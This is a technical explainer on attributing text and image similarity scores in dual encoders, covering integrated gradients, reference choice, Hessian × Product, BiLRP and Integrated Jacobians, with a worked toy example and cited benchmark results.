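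The article tested its references by removing the highest-rated pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how far the classifier's output fell. Training images, uniform noise and the blurred reference all did well. The blurred reference did especially well when pixels were removed by blurring, which suggests that a reference scores better when it resembles the method used to remove pixels. The article does not name a best reference.

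### Why the cosine has no neutral starting point

Under the dot product, measuring from zero assigns 0.2 of document 1's score to "budget" and 0.8 to "airfare", as gradient × input did. The toy score is linear, and Butler and colleagues explain that a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the reference.

A zero reference fails when the score is the cosine. As both token vectors of document 1 grow from zero, the embedding is $\alpha\,(2,1)$, which always points in the query's direction. The cosine is therefore 1 everywhere on the path except at the start, where the embedding is zero and the cosine is undefined. The gradient is zero along the rest of the path, so the contributions add up to 0 even though the document's score is 1.

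Document 2, "flights delayed", has a worse problem. At point $\alpha$ the gradient is $(0.16, 0.32)/\alpha$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0. The integrand is $0.32/\alpha$ for "flights" and $-0.32/\alpha$ for "delayed", so the two cancel at every point, but neither integral is finite. The numerical sums still look ordinary, at +1.44 and −1.44 with 50 points and +2.01 and −2.01 with 300. If the software sets the cosine of a zero vector to 0, the completeness check shows a gap of 0.6 however many points are used.

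In most real encoders, zero token vectors do not produce a zero embedding, because the layers add constants. The reference's cosine with the query is then defined, but it may be far from zero. Möller and colleagues wanted a reference that scores zero with every text. They subtracted the padding sequence's embedding from all embeddings, which moves the reference to zero, and then had to replace the cosine with the dot product. The subtraction also changes the similarity scores between other texts, so they had to retrain the model. In the toy model, subtracting (1, −2) from the embeddings of the query and document 2 would raise their cosine from 0.6 to 0.89. When both used the cosine, their best adjusted model reached a rank correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings, compared with 87.6 for the standard version.

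Another solution is to keep the cosine and choose a reference document perpendicular to the query. If each reference token is (0.5, −1), the reference embedding is (1, −2), and its cosine with (2, 1) is 0. The path to document 1 is $(1+\alpha,\ 3\alpha-2)$, which never passes through the zero vector. With ten points the contributions total 0.95, and with a hundred they total 0.995, close to the true difference of 1. The opposite tokens, (−0.5, 1), also give a cosine of 0, so they are equally neutral by this standard.

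| Score | Each reference token | budget | airfare | flights | delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | not finite | not finite |
| Cosine | (0.5, −1) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Cosine | (−0.5, 1) | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Dot product | any of these | 1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

The two usable cosine references give nearly the same contributions for document 2 but very different ones for document 1, where "airfare" contributes slightly more than "budget" under one reference and five times as much under the other. Averaging over both references, as expected gradients would, gives 0.31 for "budget" and 0.69 for "airfare".

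A token can get the same contribution from different references for different reasons. Under the dot product, "delayed" gets −1 with every reference in the table. With the zero reference, the −1 comes from the second coordinate, because "delayed" is the opposite of a good deal. With the reference (0.5, −1), it comes from the first coordinate, because the reference token has a little to do with air travel and "delayed" has nothing to do with it. The second coordinate then contributes nothing, since both tokens have the same value there.

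Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a reference that has a score near zero and lacks any signal. Both perpendicular references have a score of zero, but they still carry signal. For example, (0.5, −1) represents a bad deal with a faint connection to flying. The cosine is defined only for nonzero embeddings and depends only on their direction, so any reference will resemble some queries more than others. A reference perpendicular to one query also usually won't be perpendicular to the next.

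### Whether the axioms settle the matter

The usual defence of integrated gradients lists properties that any reasonable method should have and argues that only this method has them all. Besides completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues ask for the following:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same contributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the score gets zero.
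- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two others, so are its contributions.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the reference, get equal contributions.

The first condition rules out layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses special rules to pass shares of the score backwards through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two small networks that have identical outputs but for which this method assigns different contributions.

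Collecting the gradients along any path from the reference to the document gives a method of the same kind. The 2017 paper claimed that only such path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that only the straight path also satisfies symmetry. It took the first claim from economics, where the problem is to divide the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the borrowed theorem does not apply. Extra demand never lowers the cost of a project, so cost shares are never negative, but a network's score can fall as well as rise. They give a counterexample with a path that doubles back. To repair the claim, they add a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative contribution if moving any feature from its reference value towards its actual value never lowers the score. The methods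 that qualify are then averages over paths that never double back.

The symmetry argument also had a gap. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value, so a path can be straight in that case and curved in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap by also requiring that contributions stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among single paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight path meets both requirements.

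Contributions can also be averaged over several paths. The best-known such average is the Shapley value, computed by switching features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders. For document 1, with the cosine as the score and (0.5, −1) as the reference for each token, switching in "budget" first raises the cosine from 0 to 0.89, and "airfare" then adds 0.11. In the other order, "airfare" adds 0.66 and "budget" adds 0.34. The averages are 0.62 for "budget" and 0.38 for "airfare", so "budget" is now the more important word, even though the score and reference are unchanged.

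Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number along the whole path, and the Shapley value gives half to each. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Their practical objections to the Shapley value are that it takes a lot of computation and evaluates mixtures of input and reference that may never have appeared in training. The second objection seems weak for text, because a sentence with one word replaced by padding is arguably a less unusual input for an encoder than a row of vectors halfway between words and padding.

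The straight path has also drawn criticism for noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) notes that the path changes all pixels of an image at the same rate, and proposes an adaptive path that changes the least important ones first. On a picture of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that a small change to the input can also cause a disproportionate change in the contributions in networks whose gradients jump, but not where the gradient changes at a limited rate.

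The axioms rule out some methods but do not single one out, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. The splits of document 1 are all correct accounts of the same match. They differ because a contribution depends on the score, the reference and the path, so "airfare contributed 0.54" has no definite meaning unless all three are specified. Some conclusions hold when the reference and path change. For example, "delayed" counts against document 2 in every finite calculation here, including the Shapley value, which gives it −0.14. The relative importance of "budget" and "airfare" does change, and is therefore unreliable.

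### Comparing with a corpus instead

The score itself can also carry a comparison. Researchers came to this idea through encoders trained without labels, which raise the question of what to explain when there is only one item and no query. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, start by explaining every embedding coordinate separately and weighting each explanation by the coordinate's value. If the explanation method is linear, one calculation on a single function does the same job:

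$$g_x(\tilde x) = f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x).$$

The function holds $f(x)$ fixed while $\tilde x$ varies, so it measures how similar an altered item is to the original. With a method that satisfies completeness, the contributions add up to $\|f(x)\|^2$ minus a constant. For document 2, measured from zero, they are 4 for "flights" and 1 for "delayed". The contribution of "delayed" was −1 when the document was compared with the query, because the word's effect on the embedding makes the document less similar to the query.

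Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, replace the item's similarity to itself with its similarity to a chosen set of examples, the corpus $C$, minus its similarity to a contrasting set, the foil $V$:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(x),f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\cos\big(f(x),f(v)\big).$$

With hats again marking vectors of length 1, this is the same as

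$$\gamma(x) = \hat f(x)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\hat f(c) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\hat f(v)\Big),$$

so the whole comparison reduces to one direction, which points towards the corpus and away from the foil. Suppose the corpus is the query "cheap flights", the foil is document 2, and document 1 is the item to explain. The direction is $(2,1)/\sqrt5 - (2,-1)/\sqrt5 = (0,2)/\sqrt5$, and air travel has dropped out of it. The value of $\gamma$ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With the embedding's length held constant, so that zero can serve as the reference, "budget" gets all 0.4 and "airfare" gets nothing.

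The foil determines which score to explain, but integrated gradients applied to $\gamma$ still needs a reference input $x'$ as the starting point for measuring contributions. These contributions add up to $\gamma(x) - \gamma(x')$.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on images. They restored pixels in order of importance and tracked the probability that a classifier assigned to the corpus's class, so a larger area under the curve is better. For photographs from the corpus's own class, with integrated gradients, the area was 0.42 for their corpus score, 0.36 for similarity to the item itself and 0.27 for a random order. On a second set of small photographs, similarity to the item was slightly better, with an area of 0.40 against 0.39. The difference was much larger when the corpus came from another class, where explaining an image's similarity to itself is of little use for finding what makes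 it resemble the corpus. On X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the area was 0.65 for the corpus score and 0.39 for similarity to the item, no better than the 0.41 for a random order.

In these tests, the choice of examples seems to matter less than one might expect. A corpus of one image could work well, and results barely changed beyond about 20 images. For the foil, Lin and colleagues drew 1,500 random training images. By their formula, estimating $\gamma$ within 0.05 with 99% probability requires about 1,060 images when embeddings have no negative entries, as theirs did, and about 4,240 otherwise. That guarantee applies to the score of one input, not directly to the contributions. They warn that the method cannot explain similarity to a corpus the encoder has learned nothing about.

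## Contributions of feature pairs: second derivatives and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients, applied with the query fixed, gives each document word a single contribution to the similarity score. It can show that "airfare" supplied most of document 1's score, but not whether "airfare" matched "cheap" or "flights". Pair contributions divide the score among all pairs of a query word and a document word.

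### Splitting a dot product into pairs

For a linear encoder, which multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $W$, this division is exact and requires no derivatives. Eberle and colleagues start from this case, in which multiplying out the dot product gives

$$y(x,x') = (Wx)\cdot(Wx') = \sum_{i,i'} (w_i\cdot w_{i'})\,x_i\,x'_{i'}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs and $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W$. Every term contains one coordinate from each input, so the pairs account for the whole score.

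Summing the terms for each word pair gives one number per pair. The toy encoder passes every token vector to the embedding unchanged, so a pair's contribution is the dot product of its two token vectors.

| Document word | with "cheap" (0, 1) | with "flights" (2, 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| budget (0, 1), document 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| airfare (2, 0), document 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| flights (2, 0), document 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
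| delayed (0, −1), document 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The totals add up to 5 for document 1 and 3 for document 2, as they should. Rotating the axes changes the contributions of coordinate pairs but not of word pairs, because a rotation preserves dot products.

### Hessian × Product

In the linear formula, the factor $w_i\cdot w_{i'}$ is also the mixed second derivative of the score. It measures how much the sensitivity to $x_i$ changes when $x'_{i'}$ changes. Nonlinear encoders have such derivatives too, and Eberle and colleagues use them in a method called Hessian × Product, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives:

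$$R_{ii'} = x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}}.$$

These contributions add up to the score if scaling the input scales the embedding by the same factor. For an encoder $\phi$, this means $\phi(tx) = t\,\phi(x)$ for every $t>0$, a property called positive homogeneity. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t=1$ gives, for each embedding coordinate $m$,

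$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial \phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i} = \phi_m(x).$$

Gradient × input therefore divides every embedding coordinate exactly among the input features. Substituting this for both embeddings in the dot product gives

$$y(x,x') = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x') = \sum_{i,i'} x_i\,x'_{i'} \sum_m \frac{\partial \phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial \phi_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}}.$$

The inner sum is the mixed second derivative because $x$ affects only one embedding and $x'$ only the other. Eberle and colleagues get the same result from a Taylor expansion around copies of both inputs scaled down almost to zero. Both embeddings are almost zero there, so the terms that involve only one input disappear. Because the encoder is homogeneous, its gradients there are the same as at the original inputs.

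Despite the method's name, the formula needs only first derivatives of the encoder. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, note that methods based on input Hessians give zero in standard ReLU networks, because these networks compute functions made of linear pieces. This holds for second derivatives within one input, but the mixed derivatives across the two inputs of a dual encoder are products of first derivatives, which are generally not zero.

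ReLU networks satisfy the homogeneity condition if they have no biases, which are constants added inside a layer. Suppose the toy encoder added the constant (1, 0) to every embedding. The query and document 1 would both have the embedding (3, 1). Their score would be 10, but the pair contributions would still add up to 5. Of the missing 5 points, 2 come from the query's words paired with the document's constant, 2 from the document's words paired with the query's constant, and 1 from the two constants.

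If an encoder violates the condition in other ways, the pair contributions no longer add up to the score. If scaling an input by $t$ multiplies its embedding by $t^p$, gradient × input on each side adds up to $p$ times the embedding, and the pair contributions add up to $p^2$ times the score. An encoder that multiplies two input-dependent quantities has $p=2$, so its pair contributions add up to four times the score.

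Embeddings scaled to length 1 have $p=0$, so the total under the cosine is zero. For the perfect match between the query and document 1, the formula gives 0.16 to cheap–budget and to flights–airfare, and −0.16 to each of the other two pairs. The mixed derivatives pick out the right pairs even though the ordinary gradient was zero for this match, but they add up to 0 rather than to the cosine of 1. Holding both lengths constant gives the two right pairs 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 1.

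The derivation also leads to a practical way to compute the contributions. For each of the $h$ embedding coordinates, we run gradient × input (GI) once on each text and combine the two results:

$$\mathrm{HP}(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{GI}(\phi_m,x)\otimes \mathrm{GI}(\phi_m,x').$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. The computation takes $2h$ backward passes, or 1,536 for an embedding of 768 numbers, whereas a first-order map takes one. Eberle and colleagues compared a layer with thousands of coordinates in an image network, and reduced the computation by adding a random projection down to 100 coordinates.

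In effect, gradient × input divides each embedding into shares, one vector of $h$ numbers per word, and a pair's contribution is the dot product of the two words' shares. A document's shares do not depend on the query, so a search system could compute them once and reuse them. Opitz and colleagues warn that the Jacobians can require large amounts of memory for long inputs, but a program can sum each word's entries as it goes and store only $h$ numbers per word. Forward-mode differentiation, which follows the effect of one input direction on all outputs, can compute each word's share in a single pass, so short texts need far fewer than $2h$ passes.

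### Whether one number per word is enough

Several papers argue that explaining a similarity score requires looking at pairs of features. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, point out that a dot product or cosine multiplies the two embeddings, so every term of the score depends on both inputs. They conclude that first-order methods, which give each feature one number, offer only limited insight. (Lucas Moeller also led the 2023 paper on Siamese encoders, where his name is spelled Möller.) Opitz and colleagues write that "first-order methods do not suffice" and that similarity models require second-order ones. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) goes further and calls integrated gradients "not applicable to dual encoders".

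First-order methods still apply to similarity scores, even though these scores depend on interactions between the two inputs. The function $x x'$ is a pure interaction, but with $x'$ fixed at 3 it becomes $3x$, which integrated gradients handles like any other function. Fixing the query likewise makes the similarity score a function of the document alone. In *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, Yüksel and Kamps (2025) applied this approach to a text retriever. To compute the query's contributions, they used a reference in which padding tokens replaced the query and the document stayed the same. They did the reverse for the document's contributions.

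Varying both texts at once also works. With zero vectors as the baseline, this splits the dot product of 5 between the query and document 1 into contributions of 0.5 each from "cheap" and "budget" and 2 each from "flights" and "airfare".

First-order contributions are in fact closely related to sums of pair contributions. Integrated Jacobians, the extension of integrated gradients to pairs, shows this for any two differentiable encoders compared by a dot product. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two inputs, $r_a$ and $r_b$ their reference inputs, and $g$ the encoder of $b$. The contribution of feature $i$ of $a$ together with feature $j$ of $b$ is

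$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\,\Big(\sum_k \bar J^{\,a}_{ki}\,\bar J^{\,b}_{kj}\Big)\,(b-r_b)_j,$$

where $\bar J$ is an encoder's Jacobian averaged along the path from its reference input. To add up over all features of $b$, we need $\sum_j \bar J^{\,b}_{kj}(b-r_b)_j$. By completeness, this equals $g_k(b)-g_k(r_b)$, the change in embedding coordinate $k$ between the reference and $b$. Therefore

$$\sum_j A_{ij} = \mathrm{IG}_i(a;\,b) - \mathrm{IG}_i(a;\,r_b),$$

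where $\mathrm{IG}_i(a;b)$ is the integrated-gradients contribution of feature $i$ to the score of $a$ with $b$ fixed. Summing the pairs over one side gives the first-order contributions to the match with $b$, minus the first-order contributions to a match with the reference. The subtracted part is zero if the reference has a zero embedding. For Hessian × Product on a homogeneous encoder, the sum is exactly gradient × input on the score, as in the "Total" column of the table above.

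Similar sum rules hold for interactions between features of a single input. Butler and colleagues prove one for integrated gradients, and Baniecki and colleagues prove that Shapley interactions also add up to the first-order values.

First-order contributions do not show which query word matches which document word. Suppose a second encoder also adds up token vectors, but gives "cheap" and "budget" the vector (0.4, 0.2) and "flights" and "airfare" the vector (1.6, 0.8). The query and document 1 still have the embedding (2, 1), so their score is still 5. Each word's contribution is also unchanged, with 1 for "budget" and 4 for "airfare". But all four vectors now point in the same direction, so the second encoder does not distinguish price from travel, and only the pair contributions differ between the two encoders.

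| Pair | Toy encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| cheap–budget | 1 | 0.2 |
| cheap–airfare | 0 | 0.8 |
| flights–budget | 0 | 0.8 |
| flights–airfare | 4 | 3.2 |

Sums can also hide opposing contributions. If a document contained "first-class" with the vector (1, −2), the word would contribute +2 with "flights" and −2 with "cheap". Its first-order contribution would therefore be zero, the same as for an irrelevant word.

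Running a first-order method repeatedly can recover the pairing. Baniecki and colleagues mask other features, record how a given feature's contribution changes, and average the changes as in a Shapley value. In the original toy model, "budget" contributes 1 when the query is "cheap flights", 1 when it is "cheap" and 0 when it is "flights", so its contribution depends entirely on "cheap". Baniecki and colleagues apply this method to an image–text encoder by recomputing Grad-ECLIP's image maps for different subsets of a caption's words.

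An earlier experiment on CLIP shows how much the pairing can matter. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) joins four pictures into one image and pairs it with a text that names up to four of the objects. It then measures what share of an explanation's total weight is correct, where a correct link is positive between a word and its own picture and negative between a word and any other picture. Grad-ECLIP, a first-order method, scored 0.68 with one object but only 0.28 with four, close to the 0.25 expected by chance. Over the same range, the pair contributions of Moeller and colleagues rose from 0.73 to 0.92. This result is expected, because a map that is the same for every word cannot match four words to four different places. It does not show that the first-order contributions are wrong as totals.

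The same study also found that the method of Moeller and colleagues did not rank words and patches well when the researchers used its explanations to choose which ones to delete or insert. The researchers suspect this is because the method includes only pairs across image and text, leaving out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the same input. Their own method, FIxLIP, estimates all three by masking many combinations of tokens, and it did best. The number of pairs also makes pair explanations hard to read. A CLIP model with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 5,880 pairs across the two inputs, compared with 226 first-order contributions.

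Deciding which query words to clarify requires only each word's total contribution, not which document word it matched. Garouani and Mothe (2026), in *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, computed integrated gradients for each query word, averaged them over the top five documents, and gave the scores to a language model that rewrote the query. For "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" scored 0.648, "chicken" 0.217 and every other word less than 0.02. On a collection of biomedical texts, with the retriever SPLADE, rewriting with the scores raised a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.335 to 0.364, while rewriting without them lowered it to 0.298. On financial questions, the measure fell slightly, from 0.341 to 0.337. Garouani and Mothe did not test shuffled scores, so the gain may not depend on the scores' accuracy.

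### How BiLRP passes relevance backwards

Hessian × Product multiplies two gradients for every feature pair, so noise in either gradient affects the result. Eberle and colleagues therefore developed BiLRP, which replaces the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the score backward through the network and assigns each neuron a share of it, called the neuron's relevance.

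BiLRP divides the relevance of pairs of neurons, one from each encoder. At the top, the pair formed by the same embedding coordinate on both sides gets the product of its two values, and all other pairs get zero. These products add up to the dot product. Let $j$ and $k$ be neurons in a lower layer and the layer above it in one encoder, and $j'$ and $k'$ their counterparts in the other. For layers that compute weighted sums followed by ReLU, the rule is

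$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j\,a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j,j'} a_j\,a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}\,R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma\,\max(0,w).$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation, or output value, of neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$. A pair of neurons gets a large share of the relevance if both are active and contribute strongly to a high-relevance pair in the layer above.

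The parameter $\gamma \ge 0$ increases the influence of positive weights. Suppose a neuron receives +3 from one input and −1 from another, so its activation is 2. When $\gamma = 0$, the rule divides a relevance of 2 into shares of 3 and −1. When $\gamma = 0.5$, the +3 counts as 4.5, and the shares become 2.57 and −0.57. They still add up to 2, but they are smaller in magnitude and cancel less. For an image network, Eberle and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in the early layers and lowered it in steps to 0 near the output. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several values, use a separate rule that passes all the relevance to the neuron that supplied that value.

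Applied directly, the rule would need a table with an entry for every pair of neurons in each layer. As with Hessian × Product, a factored form avoids this:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{jm}\,R_{j'm}, \qquad R_{jm} = a_j \sum_k \rho(w_{jk})\,\frac{R_{km}}{z_k}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the total of $a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})$ over all neurons $j$ in the lower layer.

The method runs ordinary relevance propagation through each encoder $h$ times, once from each embedding coordinate, and combines the results only at the input. This gives exactly the same pair contributions as the full rule, but the computation per layer grows with $2h$ times the number of neurons instead of the number of neurons squared.

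The fractions for each pair $(k,k')$ add up to 1, so a layer's total relevance equals that of the layer above. For ReLU networks with zero biases, Eberle and colleagues prove that the pair contributions at the input therefore add up to the similarity score. A bias contributes to a neuron's activation but doesn't come from any input feature. Its share must either remain unassigned, which leaves the total below or above the similarity score, or go to input features that did not produce it.

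If $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP reduces to Hessian × Product. The denominator $z_k$ is then the activation $a_k$ of an active neuron. If we write $R_{jm} = a_j\,c_{jm}$, the activations cancel and leave

$$c_{jm} = \sum_{k:\,a_k>0} w_{jk}\,c_{km}.$$

This is the chain rule for a ReLU network. At the input, $c_{im}$ is therefore the derivative of embedding coordinate $m$, and $R_{im}$ is gradient × input. In the toy encoder, every weight connecting a token coordinate to the embedding equals 1, so $\gamma$ cancels and BiLRP gives the same pair contributions as before.

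When $\gamma$ is above zero, the contributions no longer follow from the score's derivatives, so BiLRP lacks the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues ask for. Eberle and colleagues justify their rule with a Taylor expansion in each layer, assuming that the relevance of a neuron pair is the product of the two activations and a nearly constant factor. They argue that this factor changes little but give no bound on the error. The case for a positive $\gamma$ therefore rests mainly on their tests, in which a small positive value worked better than zero.

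### Rules for transformers

Attention and layer normalization, which already distorted gradient × input, also violate the homogeneity condition. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapt BiLRP by changing the backward pass, which leaves the embeddings and the score as they were. They use the following rules, which include the remedy of Mehri and colleagues for attention and layer normalization:

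- In attention, they treat the weights $p_{ij}$ in the sum $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,h_i$ as fixed numbers, so relevance flows only through the token vectors $h_i$.
- In layer normalization, they subtract the mean as usual but treat the divisor $\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[h]}$ as fixed.
- For GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they pass on relevance in proportion to the activation. This amounts to fixing the factor by which GeLU multiplies its input.
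- All other layers use the propagation rule with $\gamma = 0$.

For a given text, these rules replace the transformer with a linear function plus a constant. Each word's share of the embedding is then its token vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, and the pair contributions are again dot products of shares. Since $\gamma$ is zero everywhere, the method is Hessian × Product applied to this linear replacement. Any improvement over plain Hessian × Product, such as the closer agreement with known word pairs that Vasileiou and Eberle report, must come from holding these quantities fixed.

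The rules bring the sum of the pair contributions much closer to the score. Vasileiou and Eberle attribute the remaining gap to biases, which produce terms that belong to no pair of words, as in the example with the constant (1, 0).

Treating attention weights as fixed leaves out why one word gets more weight than another. Suppose the toy encoder multiplies each word's vector by a weight before adding up the vectors, and that "not" adds nothing to the sum but sets the weight of the next word to zero. The document "flights not delayed" then has the embedding (2, 0) and a score of 4. With the weights fixed, the pair flights–flights gets all 4 points and every pair with "not" gets zero. These contributions add up to the score, but they don't show that deleting "not" would lower it to 3. In a real transformer, "not" usually adds something to the sum as well, so it would get a contribution, but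 that contribution would omit its effect on the weights.

The pair matrix also has no entry for "not" and "delayed", because both words are in the document. Differentiating through the attention weights could attribute the effect of "not" to it, but only in a pair with a query word such as "cheap".

Fixing the divisor in layer normalization has a similar consequence. A word that increases the spread of values in a token's vector makes the divisor larger and so shrinks everything else in that vector, but the word's contribution doesn't include this reduction. The contributions divide up the score given the weights and divisors that the model computed for these two texts. A different wording would change those weights and divisors, so predicting its score requires encoding the new text.

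## Integrated Jacobians: exact and approximate pair contributions

Hessian × Product accounts for the whole score only if the encoder is homogeneous, and BiLRP comes close to this in transformers by treating attention weights as constants. Integrated Jacobians, which Möller and colleagues introduced for Siamese text encoders in 2023, requires neither homogeneity nor constant attention weights. Like integrated gradients, it averages derivatives along a path from a reference input, and it differentiates through the whole encoder, including the attention weights. Most of its practical difficulties come from the reference inputs, which must score zero with every text.

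### From four scores to a table of word pairs

Let $s(a,b) = f(a)\cdot g(b)$ be the score of two inputs $a$ and $b$ with encoders $f$ and $g$. With reference inputs $r_a$ and $r_b$, the derivation starts from a combination of four scores:

$$D = s(a,b) - s(r_a,b) - s(a,r_b) + s(r_a,r_b).$$

Replacing $r_a$ with $a$ changes the score by $s(a,b)-s(r_a,b)$ when the other text is $b$, and by $s(a,r_b)-s(r_a,r_b)$ when the other text is the reference $r_b$. $D$ is the first change minus the second, so any effect that either text has regardless of the other cancels out.

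The next step writes $D$ as an integral. Let $x(\alpha) = r_a + \alpha(a-r_a)$ and $y(\beta) = r_b + \beta(b-r_b)$ be the straight paths from the references to the two texts. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, and doing this once for each text gives

$$D = \sum_{i,j} (a-r_a)_i\,(b-r_b)_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\big(x(\alpha),y(\beta)\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

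So far, $s$ could be any smooth function of two inputs. In a dual encoder it is $\sum_k f_k(x)\,g_k(y)$, so its mixed derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial g_k(y)}{\partial y_j}.$$

In each term, one factor depends only on $\alpha$ and the other only on $\beta$. The double integral therefore splits into products of single integrals, which are the entries of the two integrated Jacobians:

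$$\bar J^{\,a}_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \approx \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \frac{\partial f_k(x(n/N))}{\partial x_i},$$

and likewise $\bar J^{\,b}$ for the other encoder. Substituting them gives

$$D = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\,\Big(\sum_k \bar J^{\,a}_{ki}\,\bar J^{\,b}_{kj}\Big)\,(b-r_b)_j .$$

Each $A_{ij}$ corresponds to one coordinate of $a$ and one coordinate of $b$. Summing these entries over all coordinates of a token in $a$ and a token in $b$ gives one number for that pair of tokens.

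The same result has a simpler geometric form. Moving from the reference to the text moves the embedding from $f(r_a)$ to $f(a)$, and the integrated Jacobian divides this movement into one vector per token. The contribution of a token pair is the dot product of their two vectors. Adding up all pairs gives

$$D = \big(f(a)-f(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(g(b)-g(r_b)\big),$$

which also follows from multiplying out the four scores.

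The Jacobian is constant in the toy model, so averaging doesn't change it. With zero vectors as references, three of the four scores are zero, and the method reproduces the earlier table of pair contributions.

### Why the derivation fails for cross-encoders

A cross-encoder reads both texts together, so its derivative with respect to a word in one text depends on where the other text is on its path. The double-integral formula still holds, but the integral no longer splits into one integral per text. With 50 steps per path, a dual encoder needs derivatives at 100 points, whereas a cross-encoder would need them at 2,500 combinations of points. The cross-encoder would also need second derivatives, which take more computation than the products of first derivatives that are enough for a dual encoder.

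The calculation can even miss the interaction entirely. Suppose a cross-encoder computes $\max(0, x+y-1)$ from one feature of each text. The score is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 if either is 0. With both references set to zero, $D$ is 1. The mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the line $x+y=1$, where it isn't defined and standard software returns zero, so a numerical sum gives 0 for any number of steps. Most transformers are smoother than this, but the example shows that the guarantee for dual encoders doesn't extend to cross-encoders.

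The encoders must be separate, but the comparison can be more general than a dot product. The 2024 thesis *An attribution method for classification tasks in Siamese models* applies the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It uses the bilinear form $\sum_{k,l} f_k(a)\,W_{kl}\,g_l(b)$ to compare the embeddings, where $W$ is a fixed matrix of weights. Each term still contains one factor from each text, so the integrals split as before.

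### References that score zero with every text

$D$ equals the score $s(a,b)$ if the other three terms are zero or cancel. The safest way to ensure this is to use a reference whose embedding is the zero vector, but no obvious text has that embedding. Möller and colleagues therefore subtracted the embedding of a sequence of padding tokens from all embeddings and retrained the model. The padding sequence is as long as the text, so the subtracted vector can vary slightly with the text's length.

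Subtracting a constant from an encoder's output doesn't change its Jacobian, so under the dot product every pair contribution $A_{ij}$ stays the same. The exact variant changes only the model's score, from $s(a,b)$ to $D$, so that the contributions add up to it. The model must be retrained because nothing in the original training made $D$ a good measure of similarity.

The first version of the method also could not use cosine similarity. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, restored it and measured how much the shift reduced performance on the STS benchmark, a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Starting from all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used sentence encoder, they computed rank correlations with the ratings.

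| Model | Trained on the benchmark | Embedding shift | Correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | no | no | 83.4 |
| Tuned | yes | no | 87.8 |
| Exact, cosine | yes | yes | 87.5 |
| Exact, dot product (2023 version) | yes | yes | 86.0 |

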